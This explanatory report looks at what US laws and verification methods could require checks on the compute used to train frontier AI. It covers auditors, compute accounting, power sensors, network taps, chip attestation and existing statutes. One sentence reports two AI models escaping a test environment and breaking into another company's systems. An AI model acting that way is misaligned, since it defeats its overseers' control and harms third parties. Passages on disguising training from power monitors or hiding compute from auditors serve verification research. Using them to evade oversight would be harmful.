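# What laws would be needed to require compute verification for frontier AI training

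## What is compute verification, and why would it take a law?

Compute verification means using evidence other than the developer's word to check how much computing power ("compute") goes into training an AI system and what the chips involved are doing. A government might tell AI companies to report their largest training projects, let outsiders test the results, or refrain from starting certain projects, and in each case it would want to know whether they had complied. As of early December 2026, no US statute in force requires this kind of check. The bill closest to passage, the Chip Security Act, covers where exported chips are, not how they are used.

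### Chips, data centres and training runs

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers train such a model by feeding it vast quantities of data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. A training run takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, linked by fast cables in a data centre. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Much of the difficulty in compute verification arises because the same chips can do both training and inference.

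Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to police than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons for starting with compute. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, and that amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The clusters are large enough to notice, sellers and governments can withhold chips, and inspectors can count chips and measure how much computing they do. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

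Chips get harder to count as they move further from the factory. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), NVIDIA, a leading chip designer, sells some chips directly to the companies that use them and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. It sells the rest to a few large distributors, which pass them on to many small resellers around the world.

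Not every worrying use of AI needs a giant data centre. Avellar and Grunewald caution that weapons development, for example, may not take an exceptional amount of compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, therefore covers only activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for multiple months. A law on frontier training would apply at about that scale, so most universities and small firms would fall outside it.

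### From chips to operations

Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation is a FLOP (a "floating-point operation"), and a large run takes around 10^26 of them, a one followed by 26 zeros. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula an auditor would use:

FLOP = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of activity × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves in practice; chips spend much of their time waiting for data. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, a data-centre chip, lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips numbers set to zero. The peak is half as high without the shortcut, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes for its own cluster, or about 989 trillion. At an assumed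 40% utilisation, one chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which adds up to about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^26 FLOP in that time therefore takes about 29,000 chips.

The 40% is an assumption. At 30% the same run takes about 39,000 chips, and at 50% about 23,000. An inspector who mistook the sparsity figure for the ordinary peak would credit every chip with twice the work it did. The number of chips needed also depends on how long the run lasts. At 40%, 14,500 chips could finish it in 200 days, and 100,000 chips in 29. An inspector therefore needs a record of use to establish what a company did, because a chip count shows only what it could do in a given period.

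Lawmakers can turn such totals into a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Thresholds are appealing because developers can work out in advance whether a planned run will cross one, and the duties don't apply to anyone below it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that nobody can verify or enforce thresholds and reporting duties without visibility into compute use. Avellar and Grunewald add that a customer could spread its work over several cloud providers so that no single provider sees enough compute to report. Baker and colleagues concede that proving a run stayed below a certain number of operations does not prove that the number was well chosen.

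### Where, who, how much and what for

A verification law could ask companies to prove four quite different things.

| Claim | What someone has to prove | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Which country or region a chip is in | Shipping papers, site inspections, signal delays to servers at known places |
| Control | Who owns the chip or rents time on it | Corporate records, identity checks on customers |
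| Amount | How many operations the chips performed in a given period | Allocation logs, billing records, power use |
| Purpose | Whether the work was training, inference or something else | Records of code and data, reruns of samples of the work |

A government can know where every chip is without knowing who is using it. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US-designed chips, but, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, it appeared that they could rent time on them in other countries, and data centres went up in Southeast Asia to supply it. A location check on one of those chips would have correctly placed it in, say, Malaysia, without revealing that a company in China was using it.

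In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, moved against the practice with a rule on remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule depends on who receives the computing power, regardless of where the data centre is, and it can apply to chips already installed if the operator later starts serving a restricted customer. The rule controls access, but its limit is based on processing capacity, so it does not establish how much computing a customer did or whether it was for training.

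The same gap exists within the United States. Suppose a US company has 100,000 registered H100s in one building in Texas. By the arithmetic above, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month and spend the other eleven serving customers, and its location and ownership records would be the same as if it had never trained a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that training draws high power for long stretches, but that power readings alone cannot distinguish it from climate simulation or financial modelling. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the aim of checking chip use as permitting inference while forbidding large-scale training. A rule like that needs evidence of what the chips are computing.

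Knowing where chips are is still useful. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that a company's declared uses of its chips are what it says they are, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre. An inventory of where chips went helps with that, but it is a poor substitute for looking at what the known chips are doing.

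### The letter that made the question practical

Until the summer of 2026 this was mainly a concern of researchers. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

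According to a tally in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published the next day, the signatories made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But they were unusually senior, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

The signatories asked the government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as companies automate AI research. They worried that AI systems may soon do much of the work of designing their successors, faster than people can follow. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan connects the timing with a security breach that OpenAI had just disclosed, in which two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

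The letter mentions neither chips nor any particular law. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, makes the link to chips by giving examples of what companies might have to prove under a pacing agreement. The first is that a given set of chips is doing only inference and no training. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in verification being required, but the example is fair because it is hard to see how anyone could pace training without some way to recognise it.

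### Would a company's word be enough?

The signatories said they turned to government because of competition. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described an industry in which no lab can slow down alone without falling behind. The same problem undermines voluntary reporting. Suppose two companies agree to keep every training run below 10^26 FLOP until they have solved some safety problem. If both comply, neither loses ground. If one secretly exceeds the limit and reports a smaller figure, it gets the better model, and its rival finds out late or never. Both companies can foresee this, so each has reason to doubt the other's figures and to understate its own.

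It is hard for outsiders to correct a company's own reports because the company or its cloud provider holds the relevant logs and billing records. Companies' past promises also offer limited reassurance. Baker and colleagues cite reports from 2024 that leading AI companies fell short of commitments to invest in safety and rushed products to release. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that outside verification is still needed even when companies self-report.

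*How to pace the US frontier*, which a group of AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote the week after the letter, makes a respectable opposing case that rules within one country may not need elaborate verification. If penalties were harsh, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. The group would prefer embedded auditors, who are outside inspectors with roughly an employee's access, and thinks that these, backed by government enforcement, should suffice domestically. It even finds it plausible that coordination among companies could be enough for some of its proposals.

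Some of this already happens voluntarily. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had employee-level access at Anthropic, and several companies have given it information for a report on frontier risks. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the labs to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing their work.

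Most of the AI Futures Project's argument, though, is against special hardware, not against a law. The group expects companies not to share sensitive information voluntarily, because doing so is not in their competitive interest, and it warns that any one of them could abandon a voluntary scheme and restart the race. It also notes that a government agency with the power to compel audits might require an act of Congress. Antitrust law is a further difficulty for agreements between competitors, as Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, mentioned when he signed the July letter.

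Voluntary audits may well be adequate while a company has little to lose from them. They are harder to rely on when a company would rather keep its records closed and its rivals must decide whether to trust it.

### Statutes, rules and orders

"A law" can mean several things in Washington. One is a statute, an act that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. A statute can place new duties on private companies, set penalties, and give an agency money and powers. It stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

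An agency rule is a regulation that a body such as BIS issues under powers Congress has already given it. Rules can take effect quickly. BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, to take effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. Rules are also easier to undo than laws. The same document rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-administration regulation on chip exports that BIS had already declined to enforce.

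A rule must also stay within the limits of the statute behind it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and that it had pushed for a bill, apparently believing it needed one. BIS then issued a rule instead, which a company could challenge by arguing that Congress never gave the agency that power.

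An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can set them to work at once, but it cannot by itself give them powers they lack. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an order in which President Trump directed several departments to identify and challenge state AI laws. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that "an executive order can't block states".

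How far Congress would go depends on political will, which this report divides into three levels. Low political will supports research, reporting and funding. Moderate political will supports binding duties on AI developers. High political will supports limits on training, up to and including a pause.

In September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he had yet to see a serious AI bill reach the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He also said that both the large developers and safety advocates were already prepared to support disclosure and third-party auditing. The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. In an NBC exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their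 choice.

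## Which ways of checking chip use are ready to be written into law?

A law that orders companies to prove how they used their chips achieves little unless inspectors know how to check the proof. Researchers have proposed several ways of checking, from reading a company's logs to sealing its chips in tamper-proof enclosures. Some would work on the chips already in data centres, while others need hardware that nobody has made yet.

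Whether a method is good enough also depends on who might cheat. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester distinguishes commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups and governments. A firm trying to avoid a reporting duty will mostly look for gaps in software, while a government has laboratories that can take chips apart. Ansari doubts that even a government could tamper with thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a flaw slipped into a design before manufacture. A domestic law mainly has to withstand cheating by companies, whereas an agreement between the US and China would have to withstand cheating by governments.

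### Auditors and company records

The simplest method uses records that already exist. For billing and catching fraud, cloud companies log which chips each customer uses, for how long, how the chips connect to one another and how much power they draw. An embedded auditor would first compare a list of the company's data centres and chips with purchase records. The auditor would then pick some jobs from the scheduling log, which shows which chips each job used, and examine them closely by reading the code, questioning the engineers who launched them and checking that the power bill is consistent with the jobs.

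If all these records agree, the auditor has good evidence of which large jobs the company ran, because a convincing fake would require altering several sets of records kept by different people. But an auditor with an employee's access can also see confidential information such as model designs, customer names and research plans. The method also works only if the auditor sees every relevant record. As Ansari points out, a cloud provider's records do not cover chips that a customer owns.

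Auditors can also use whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Baker and colleagues consider both relatively simple and well precedented, but they are unsure how well either works, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. These methods will probably work better under a domestic law than under a treaty, because an engineer who reports a US company's hidden training run to a government that has promised protection has much less to fear than one who reports a secret government project.

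### Compute accounting

Suppose the auditor has a complete list of chips. Compute accounting starts from everything those chips could have done, subtracts the work that the auditor has verified, and asks whether the remainder is large enough to matter. Take a data centre with 30,000 H100s over a 90-day reporting period:

30,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 64.8 million chip-hours

If the auditor verifies 60 million of these chip-hours as inference, 4.8 million remain, or about 1.7 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the chips could have performed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, which is 7% of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

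That conclusion holds even under assumptions quite generous to the cheat. If the chips somehow ran at their full theoretical peak, the remainder would allow 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Switching to 8-bit numbers, which chips of this kind can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, would raise that to 3.4 × 10^25, only a third of what the run needs.

The example makes the method look a little better than it is. At 40% utilisation, the whole data centre could perform only 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so it would need about another week to complete a 10^26 run even if it served no customers. Larger fleets are harder to check. If a company with 500,000 chips left the same 7.4% of its hours unexplained, that would be about 80 million chip-hours, enough for 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP. A law that tolerated a fixed percentage of unexplained hours would therefore become looser as companies bought more chips. Unexplained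 hours from several sites or successive quarters can also add up, so the auditor needs a running total for the whole company.

Accounting reveals relatively little about the company, mainly its capacity and a breakdown of what it did. But its reliability depends on how the auditor verified the 60 million hours. While a model writes an answer, the chip often waits for data from memory, and a second program could use the idle arithmetic capacity. An auditor who knows only that a chip was serving customers therefore can't be sure that it did nothing else. Most of the technical methods below are meant to give the auditor that assurance.

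### Measuring power from outside

Every operation takes energy, so a meter on the power cable ought to show how much a chip is doing. The meter can belong to the inspector, and it needs no software that the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden work such a meter could rule out. Their starting point is a simple relation:

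power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and its voltage, all of which the operator can choose. The same reading could therefore come from a modest number of high-energy operations or a large number of low-energy ones. The team measured the range of energy per operation on NVIDIA A100s, an older data-centre chip, and calculated the most computing that an operator could hide behind a given reading, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared number format.

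In the worst case the share was 1.16. It can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format. This bound is deliberately pessimistic. It sets each unknown to the value that helps a cheat most, and there may be no real schedule of work that achieves all those values together. But one schedule the team devised hid a share of at least 0.41. In the most restricted case, where the inspector could, among other things, rerun the declared work under observed chip settings, the share fell to 0.059.

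If the A100 figures carry over to the 30,000 H100s above, an operator checked only by the meter could hide 0.41 of peak capacity over 90 days. That is about 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or nearly a whole 10^26 run. If the inspector can also rerun the work, the operator could hide 0.059 of peak capacity, which is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or a seventh of such a run.

A sensor may be better at recognising what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models in training and inference and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly by a brief dip in power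 when the model's internal numbers change.

The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training. They tested detection software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule aimed at the power dip raised detection of that disguise to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time, and either makes a hidden run easier to notice.

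In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that flagged anything that departed from recordings of permitted work. Only permitted work was recorded for this purpose, so the software was not taught what training looks like. On a day of test recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

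One false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip would become about 3,400 an hour across 30,000 chips in a data centre. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the test chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and was serving a model for less than half an hour. A real system would have to combine readings or watch a sample of chips.

The monitor also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that leaving out a legitimate activity usually caused constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. But if the operator included training in the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need to witness the recording and occasionally test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves. Even a correct alarm proves only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear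 safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

Both experiments used one chip, and Kimpson's used one small model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same team that studied hidden compute on A100s, reports that a single meter for a whole facility can detect synchronised training inside declared inference, but the study used simulated power traces. Nobody has yet shown that these sensors work across a live frontier data centre.

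### Network taps and partial recomputation

A more direct approach is to record what goes in and out of the chips and then rerun some of the computation. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system of this kind.

1. The operator declares its jobs, including the code, the data and the model for each.
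2. A network tap, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it, turns each message into a hash. This is a short fingerprint that changes if the message changes, and from which nobody can practically reconstruct the message.
3. The tap signs and timestamps the hashes and sends them to the inspector. The operator keeps the messages themselves.
4. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching messages inside a secure facility.
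5. Computers in that facility rerun the chosen pieces of work and compare the results with the originals.

If the results match, the inspector knows that the declared work produced the traffic. Each side can rerun the work on machines it trusts and compare answers, so neither has to trust the other's chips. According to Cankaya's system overview, the secure facility should release only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on in advance, so the inspector never takes away the model or the customers' data.

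A fairly small sample can be enough to catch a hidden run. In the accounting example, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 7 million chip-hours, or 12% of the hours that the operator declared as inference. If the operator had used those hours for the hidden run and falsely recorded them as inference, 40 random checks would have about a 99% chance of hitting at least one false record. This calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record and that the hidden work replaced declared work rather than running alongside it. Spotting a second job requires an estimate of how fast the chips should have finished the first one, and Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the unsolved research problems.

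Rerunning a calculation on different chips can give slightly different numbers, so the inspector needs to know how much difference can occur without cheating. *OVIG* (2026) describes a way to check training by replaying selected steps and setting the permitted difference by experiment. A cryptographic proof would avoid repeating any work, but such proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

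The cost of the taps depends on where they go. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, puts taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world at less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost (under $1 million for a $10 billion site). It estimates that optical taps on the much heavier traffic between chips would cost 0.2% to 1.5% ($20 million to $150 million for the same site). Stock exchanges already use similar equipment on very fast connections. Short copper cables inside server racks are harder to tap, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture the parts.

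Taps at the edge of the building don't directly prevent a hidden workload, but they make it hard to get the results out, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Cankaya adds that instructions also have to enter through the edge, so a perfect record there would in principle be enough. In practice, small amounts of information can be hidden in the timing or formatting of legitimate traffic, and any unmonitored connection would defeat the system. Taps inside the data centre provide a second line of defence.

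These devices would be suitable for a domestic law sooner than for a treaty. A US agency could send inspectors to watch the installation, check for stray cables and return without notice. Under a treaty, rival states would first have to agree on whose equipment to allow into the building.

### Certificates signed by the chip

The chip itself would be the most convenient source of evidence about how it is used, and some NVIDIA chips already have part of what this would require. The H100 contains a secret key, fused in by the manufacturer, and checks that its basic software has a valid signature before it starts. It can then produce a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. This is called attestation, and cloud companies offer it to customers who want assurance that nobody has tampered with a rented machine.

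For a workload certificate, the chip would also record hashes of a job's model, code and data and sign the record. An inspector would check the signature and compare the hashes with a list of permitted jobs. The certificate could show that a job used an approved model without disclosing the model, so in principle it gives strong evidence and reveals very little. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

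An inspector who relies on a certificate has to trust the chip's designer, its factory and its software. Security researchers have repeatedly found flaws in similar features on ordinary processors. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100's protections are meant to keep cloud customers from interfering with one another and do not defend the chip against an owner who attacks it physically. The paper, citing a 2025 report, adds that these features did not work across many chips at once, which frontier training requires. NVIDIA had by then suggested that its next generation would remove this restriction, so this may have improved.

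Certificates also provide no evidence about chips that don't issue them, such as older chips without the feature or chips on which a company has switched it off. A law could require certificates from every chip above a certain performance level, but owners might then have to replace equipment they had just bought.

### Slower links and purpose-built enclosures

A government could try to make large training runs impractical instead of watching for them. Thousands of chips can train one model together only if they exchange results quickly. One proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comment, would let chips communicate at full speed within an approved group and limit them to less than one gigabyte a second outside it. Inspectors would need to check only that the limit was in place, so they would learn almost nothing about a company's work.

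Nobody makes chips with such a limit, and its premise, that training needs fast connections between chips, is weakening. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with the largest runs. Ansari found no analysis of what speed would block frontier training without restricting legitimate scientific computing, and rates the on-chip version as speculative. A limit on cluster size, which inspectors could check from the cluster's external cabling, is closer to practical use.

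The most ambitious proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). A "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. All instructions and data would pass through this processor, so it could count operations, record hashes of the training data and check the work against agreed rules. It could even support a negative claim, such as that the chip did no training in a given month. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its keys and perhaps permanently disable the chip.

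FlexHEG combines the functions of an operation counter, a tap and a certificate, and it could report a simple pass or fail. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they accept that early versions may be less secure and handle only simpler rules, and that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip. Whoever controls a device that can disable a chip also has power over the chip's owner, and Ansari expects importing countries to object if the US government has that control.

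Some ways of counting operations need less extra hardware. AI chips already have performance counters, which engineers use to find faults, but their readings pass through software that a determined owner could alter. Another design spreads about 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each with around 40,000 transistors. Together they would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, although Ansari suspects that proper protection against physical attacks would need larger blocks.

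### How the surveys rate the methods

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers 20 mechanisms, seven for monitoring chips, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcing rules. Ansari grades each mechanism's technical readiness on a four-point scale and gives some a split grade because one version is further along than another.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud records, coarse power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
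| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, software checks of chip location, attestation that builds on commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip operation counters, proofs of training, FlexHEG |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear route to construction | On-chip link limits, training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval |

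Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are also the least mature. Records and identity checks can support a domestic reporting regime, but they depend on a regulator's authority over the companies that hold them. Rival governments would want evidence they could check without that authority, and Ansari looks to on-chip counters, proofs of training and FlexHEG to provide it. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, work that began in early 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035.

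That may be too late, because a few countries can impose new chip features on everyone else only while a few manufacturers make nearly all the advanced chips. This advantage lasts until about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic one. Both dates are guesses. The grades are also partly guesses, since they come from one author's reading of published work rather than a panel of engineers.

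Physical inspection is an exception to the finding. Ansari rates it as deployable today and places it at the core of a future treaty. Inspectors can't watch every chip continuously, but they can count chips, look for unexpected cables and secure the meters and taps that do run continuously. Some of the research has also advanced since April. The survey found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, but Kimpson's November experiment provides one for a single chip.

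In July 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chip, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could verify an agreement by itself, and a cheater facing several would have to defeat them all. They place FlexHEG with the network taps because some FlexHEG devices could be fitted around existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

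Baker and colleagues are more hopeful than Ansari that states could verify an agreement, because they identified a plausible answer to every technical problem they found. They largely agree with Ansari about what is ready now. They expect the three layers that rely on people to offer some assurance with little preparation, but warn that a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until research and testing progress substantially.

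Ansari recommends that governments fund the immature mechanisms and not pass laws that assume they already work. This seems right for a law that requires a particular device. A company can't comply with an order to install an operation counter that nobody sells, so the agency would have to waive the rule or ignore it.

### The first pilots

Two companies are trying to turn these ideas into working systems. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. It also hosted the chips and probes for both current-sensor experiments described above. The data from those experiments is public, but as of early December 2026 Amodo does not appear to have published results from the rack.

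Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project on two servers with eight H100s each. The project will test claims about where the computing takes place, whether the jobs match what the operator declared, and which model is loaded. The servers are in a government-funded research institute and will run real work during the tests. Lucid builds the system, and the institute's specialists try to break it with a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance. Before testing begins, the two sides agree to publish the results, including failures.

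The project has 18 months, and no test results seem to have appeared yet. One of its targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. That would be useful progress, but a lot of computing could still go undetected in a large fleet. For the 30,000-chip data centre, a 10% error is about 6.5 million chip-hours, more than the unexplained remainder in the accounting example.

Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to scale up to 100,000. It also cites grades from an Amodo progress report, which show good progress on the basic algorithms for recomputation but not on most of the practical work. Security for the recomputation servers, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical audits were behind schedule, and hostile testing of recomputation had not begun.

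A law passed in 2027 could therefore use the first two methods in the table below immediately, and could require companies to allow trials of sensors and taps. The final column is a judgement based on the evidence above. "Company" there means a US firm whose sites inspectors can enter and whose managers face penalties for lying.

| Method | Readiness | Needs new chips? | Adequate against a company, or also a state? |
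|---|---|---|---|
| Records checked by embedded auditors | Usable now | No | Company; too dependent on honest records to satisfy a rival state |
| Compute accounting | Usable now where auditors can verify most chip-hours | No | Company; a state only with independent evidence of chip use and a search for hidden sites |
| Power and current sensors | Single-chip experiments and simulations | No | Neither alone yet; useful support for an audit |
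| Network taps with partial recomputation | Parts exist; pilot under way | No | Company if pilots succeed; intended for states but unproven |
| Signed workload certificates | Partial features on sale; secure version needs research | Often, for the secure version | Company in limited uses; not yet a state |
| Limits on links between chips | On-chip version speculative; external limits closer | Yes for the on-chip version | Weak against both if distributed training keeps improving |
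| FlexHEG | Needs research and a prototype | New enclosures at least; redesigned hardware for the strongest versions | Intended for both; available for neither |

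## What can governments already require without a new law?

Auditing and compute accounting, the two methods that work today, depend on someone having the power to demand a company's records. Some US officials already have such powers. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research institute LawAI, found that these powers could not support a federal system for tracking and licensing frontier AI, but that several existing laws could support parts of one. The most useful for compute are the Defense Production Act, the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

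### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the president steer industry for national defence, and has since widened that term to cover many other emergencies. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary to carry out the act. He can also require regular reports, take sworn testimony and inspect records and premises. The section applies to any person, so it can cover chip designers, cloud providers and AI developers. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, though a fine of that size is negligible for a frontier developer.

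On paper that is close to what an embedded auditor needs, but BIS, which exercises the power for the president, has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence, and each survey describes an industry at one moment. According to LawAI, BIS last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush objected that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would intrude on Americans' lives. His remark has no legal force, but it shows how unusual a permanent reporting duty would be. A reporting scheme under section 705 would also last only as long as Congress keeps renewing the act, and the six-year term Congress set in 2019 ran out in September 2025.

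Section 708 of the act is relevant to the antitrust problem that one signatory of the July letter raised. It lets the president approve a voluntary agreement among companies, giving them a defence against antitrust suits over what they do to carry it out. LawAI's possible example is an agreement to pause training runs or limit how fast they grow. Section 708 would let companies cooperate on this but would not require any of them to join.

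The president also has powers over contracts and supplies, which in theory could let the government allocate scarce chips only to companies that accept inspections. LawAI considers this unlikely, since no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the milder power to put government orders first, mainly to increase production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies.

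### The reporting scheme of 2023 and 2024

The federal government has tried once to make developers report their training compute. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act. It told the Commerce Department to require companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report, among other things, how they trained the models, how they protected them from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

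The order also required anyone with a large enough computing cluster to report where it was and how much computing power it had. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. Commerce announced that it had started requiring reports by 29 January 2024, but it did not publish the details.

BIS proposed a permanent version in September 2024. Every quarter, companies would have had to tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. The proposal kept the cluster threshold at a peak of 10^20 operations a second, specified that this excluded the sparsity shortcut, and raised the threshold for connection speed to 300 gigabits a second. BIS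 expected that no more than about 15 companies would have to report.

The two thresholds do not fit together very well. At the H100's ordinary peak, a cluster needs about 101,000 chips to reach 10^20. The 29,000 H100s that could finish a 10^26 run in a hundred days would have been far below that. Their owner would have had to report the run but not the cluster, so if the owner did not report the run, BIS would have had no declared cluster to ask about. The scheme also relied on companies' answers, since neither the order nor the proposal set up a programme of inspections or a way to check the reported figures.

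President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and BIS never finalised the rule. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could try again under the same law if it was still in force.

### Export controls and emergency powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control goods, software and technology that leave the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". BIS can demand records from companies subject to the act and can check on a foreign buyer before granting a licence and after the goods arrive.

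BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip sales to China only if, among other things, the buyer screens its own remote customers and total shipments of the product stay below half of US sales. BIS could in principle also require a foreign data centre to provide usage records as a licence condition, and a company that wants the chips badly enough would probably agree.

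This power applies only when there is an export. When a US company trains a model in Texas on chips it bought from another US company, nothing leaves the country. Commerce might argue that sharing controlled technology with the company's foreign employees counts as an export, but that would be an indirect way to find out how many operations a training run took. The regulations also generally exempt software that anyone can obtain, so they do little about models that developers publish openly.

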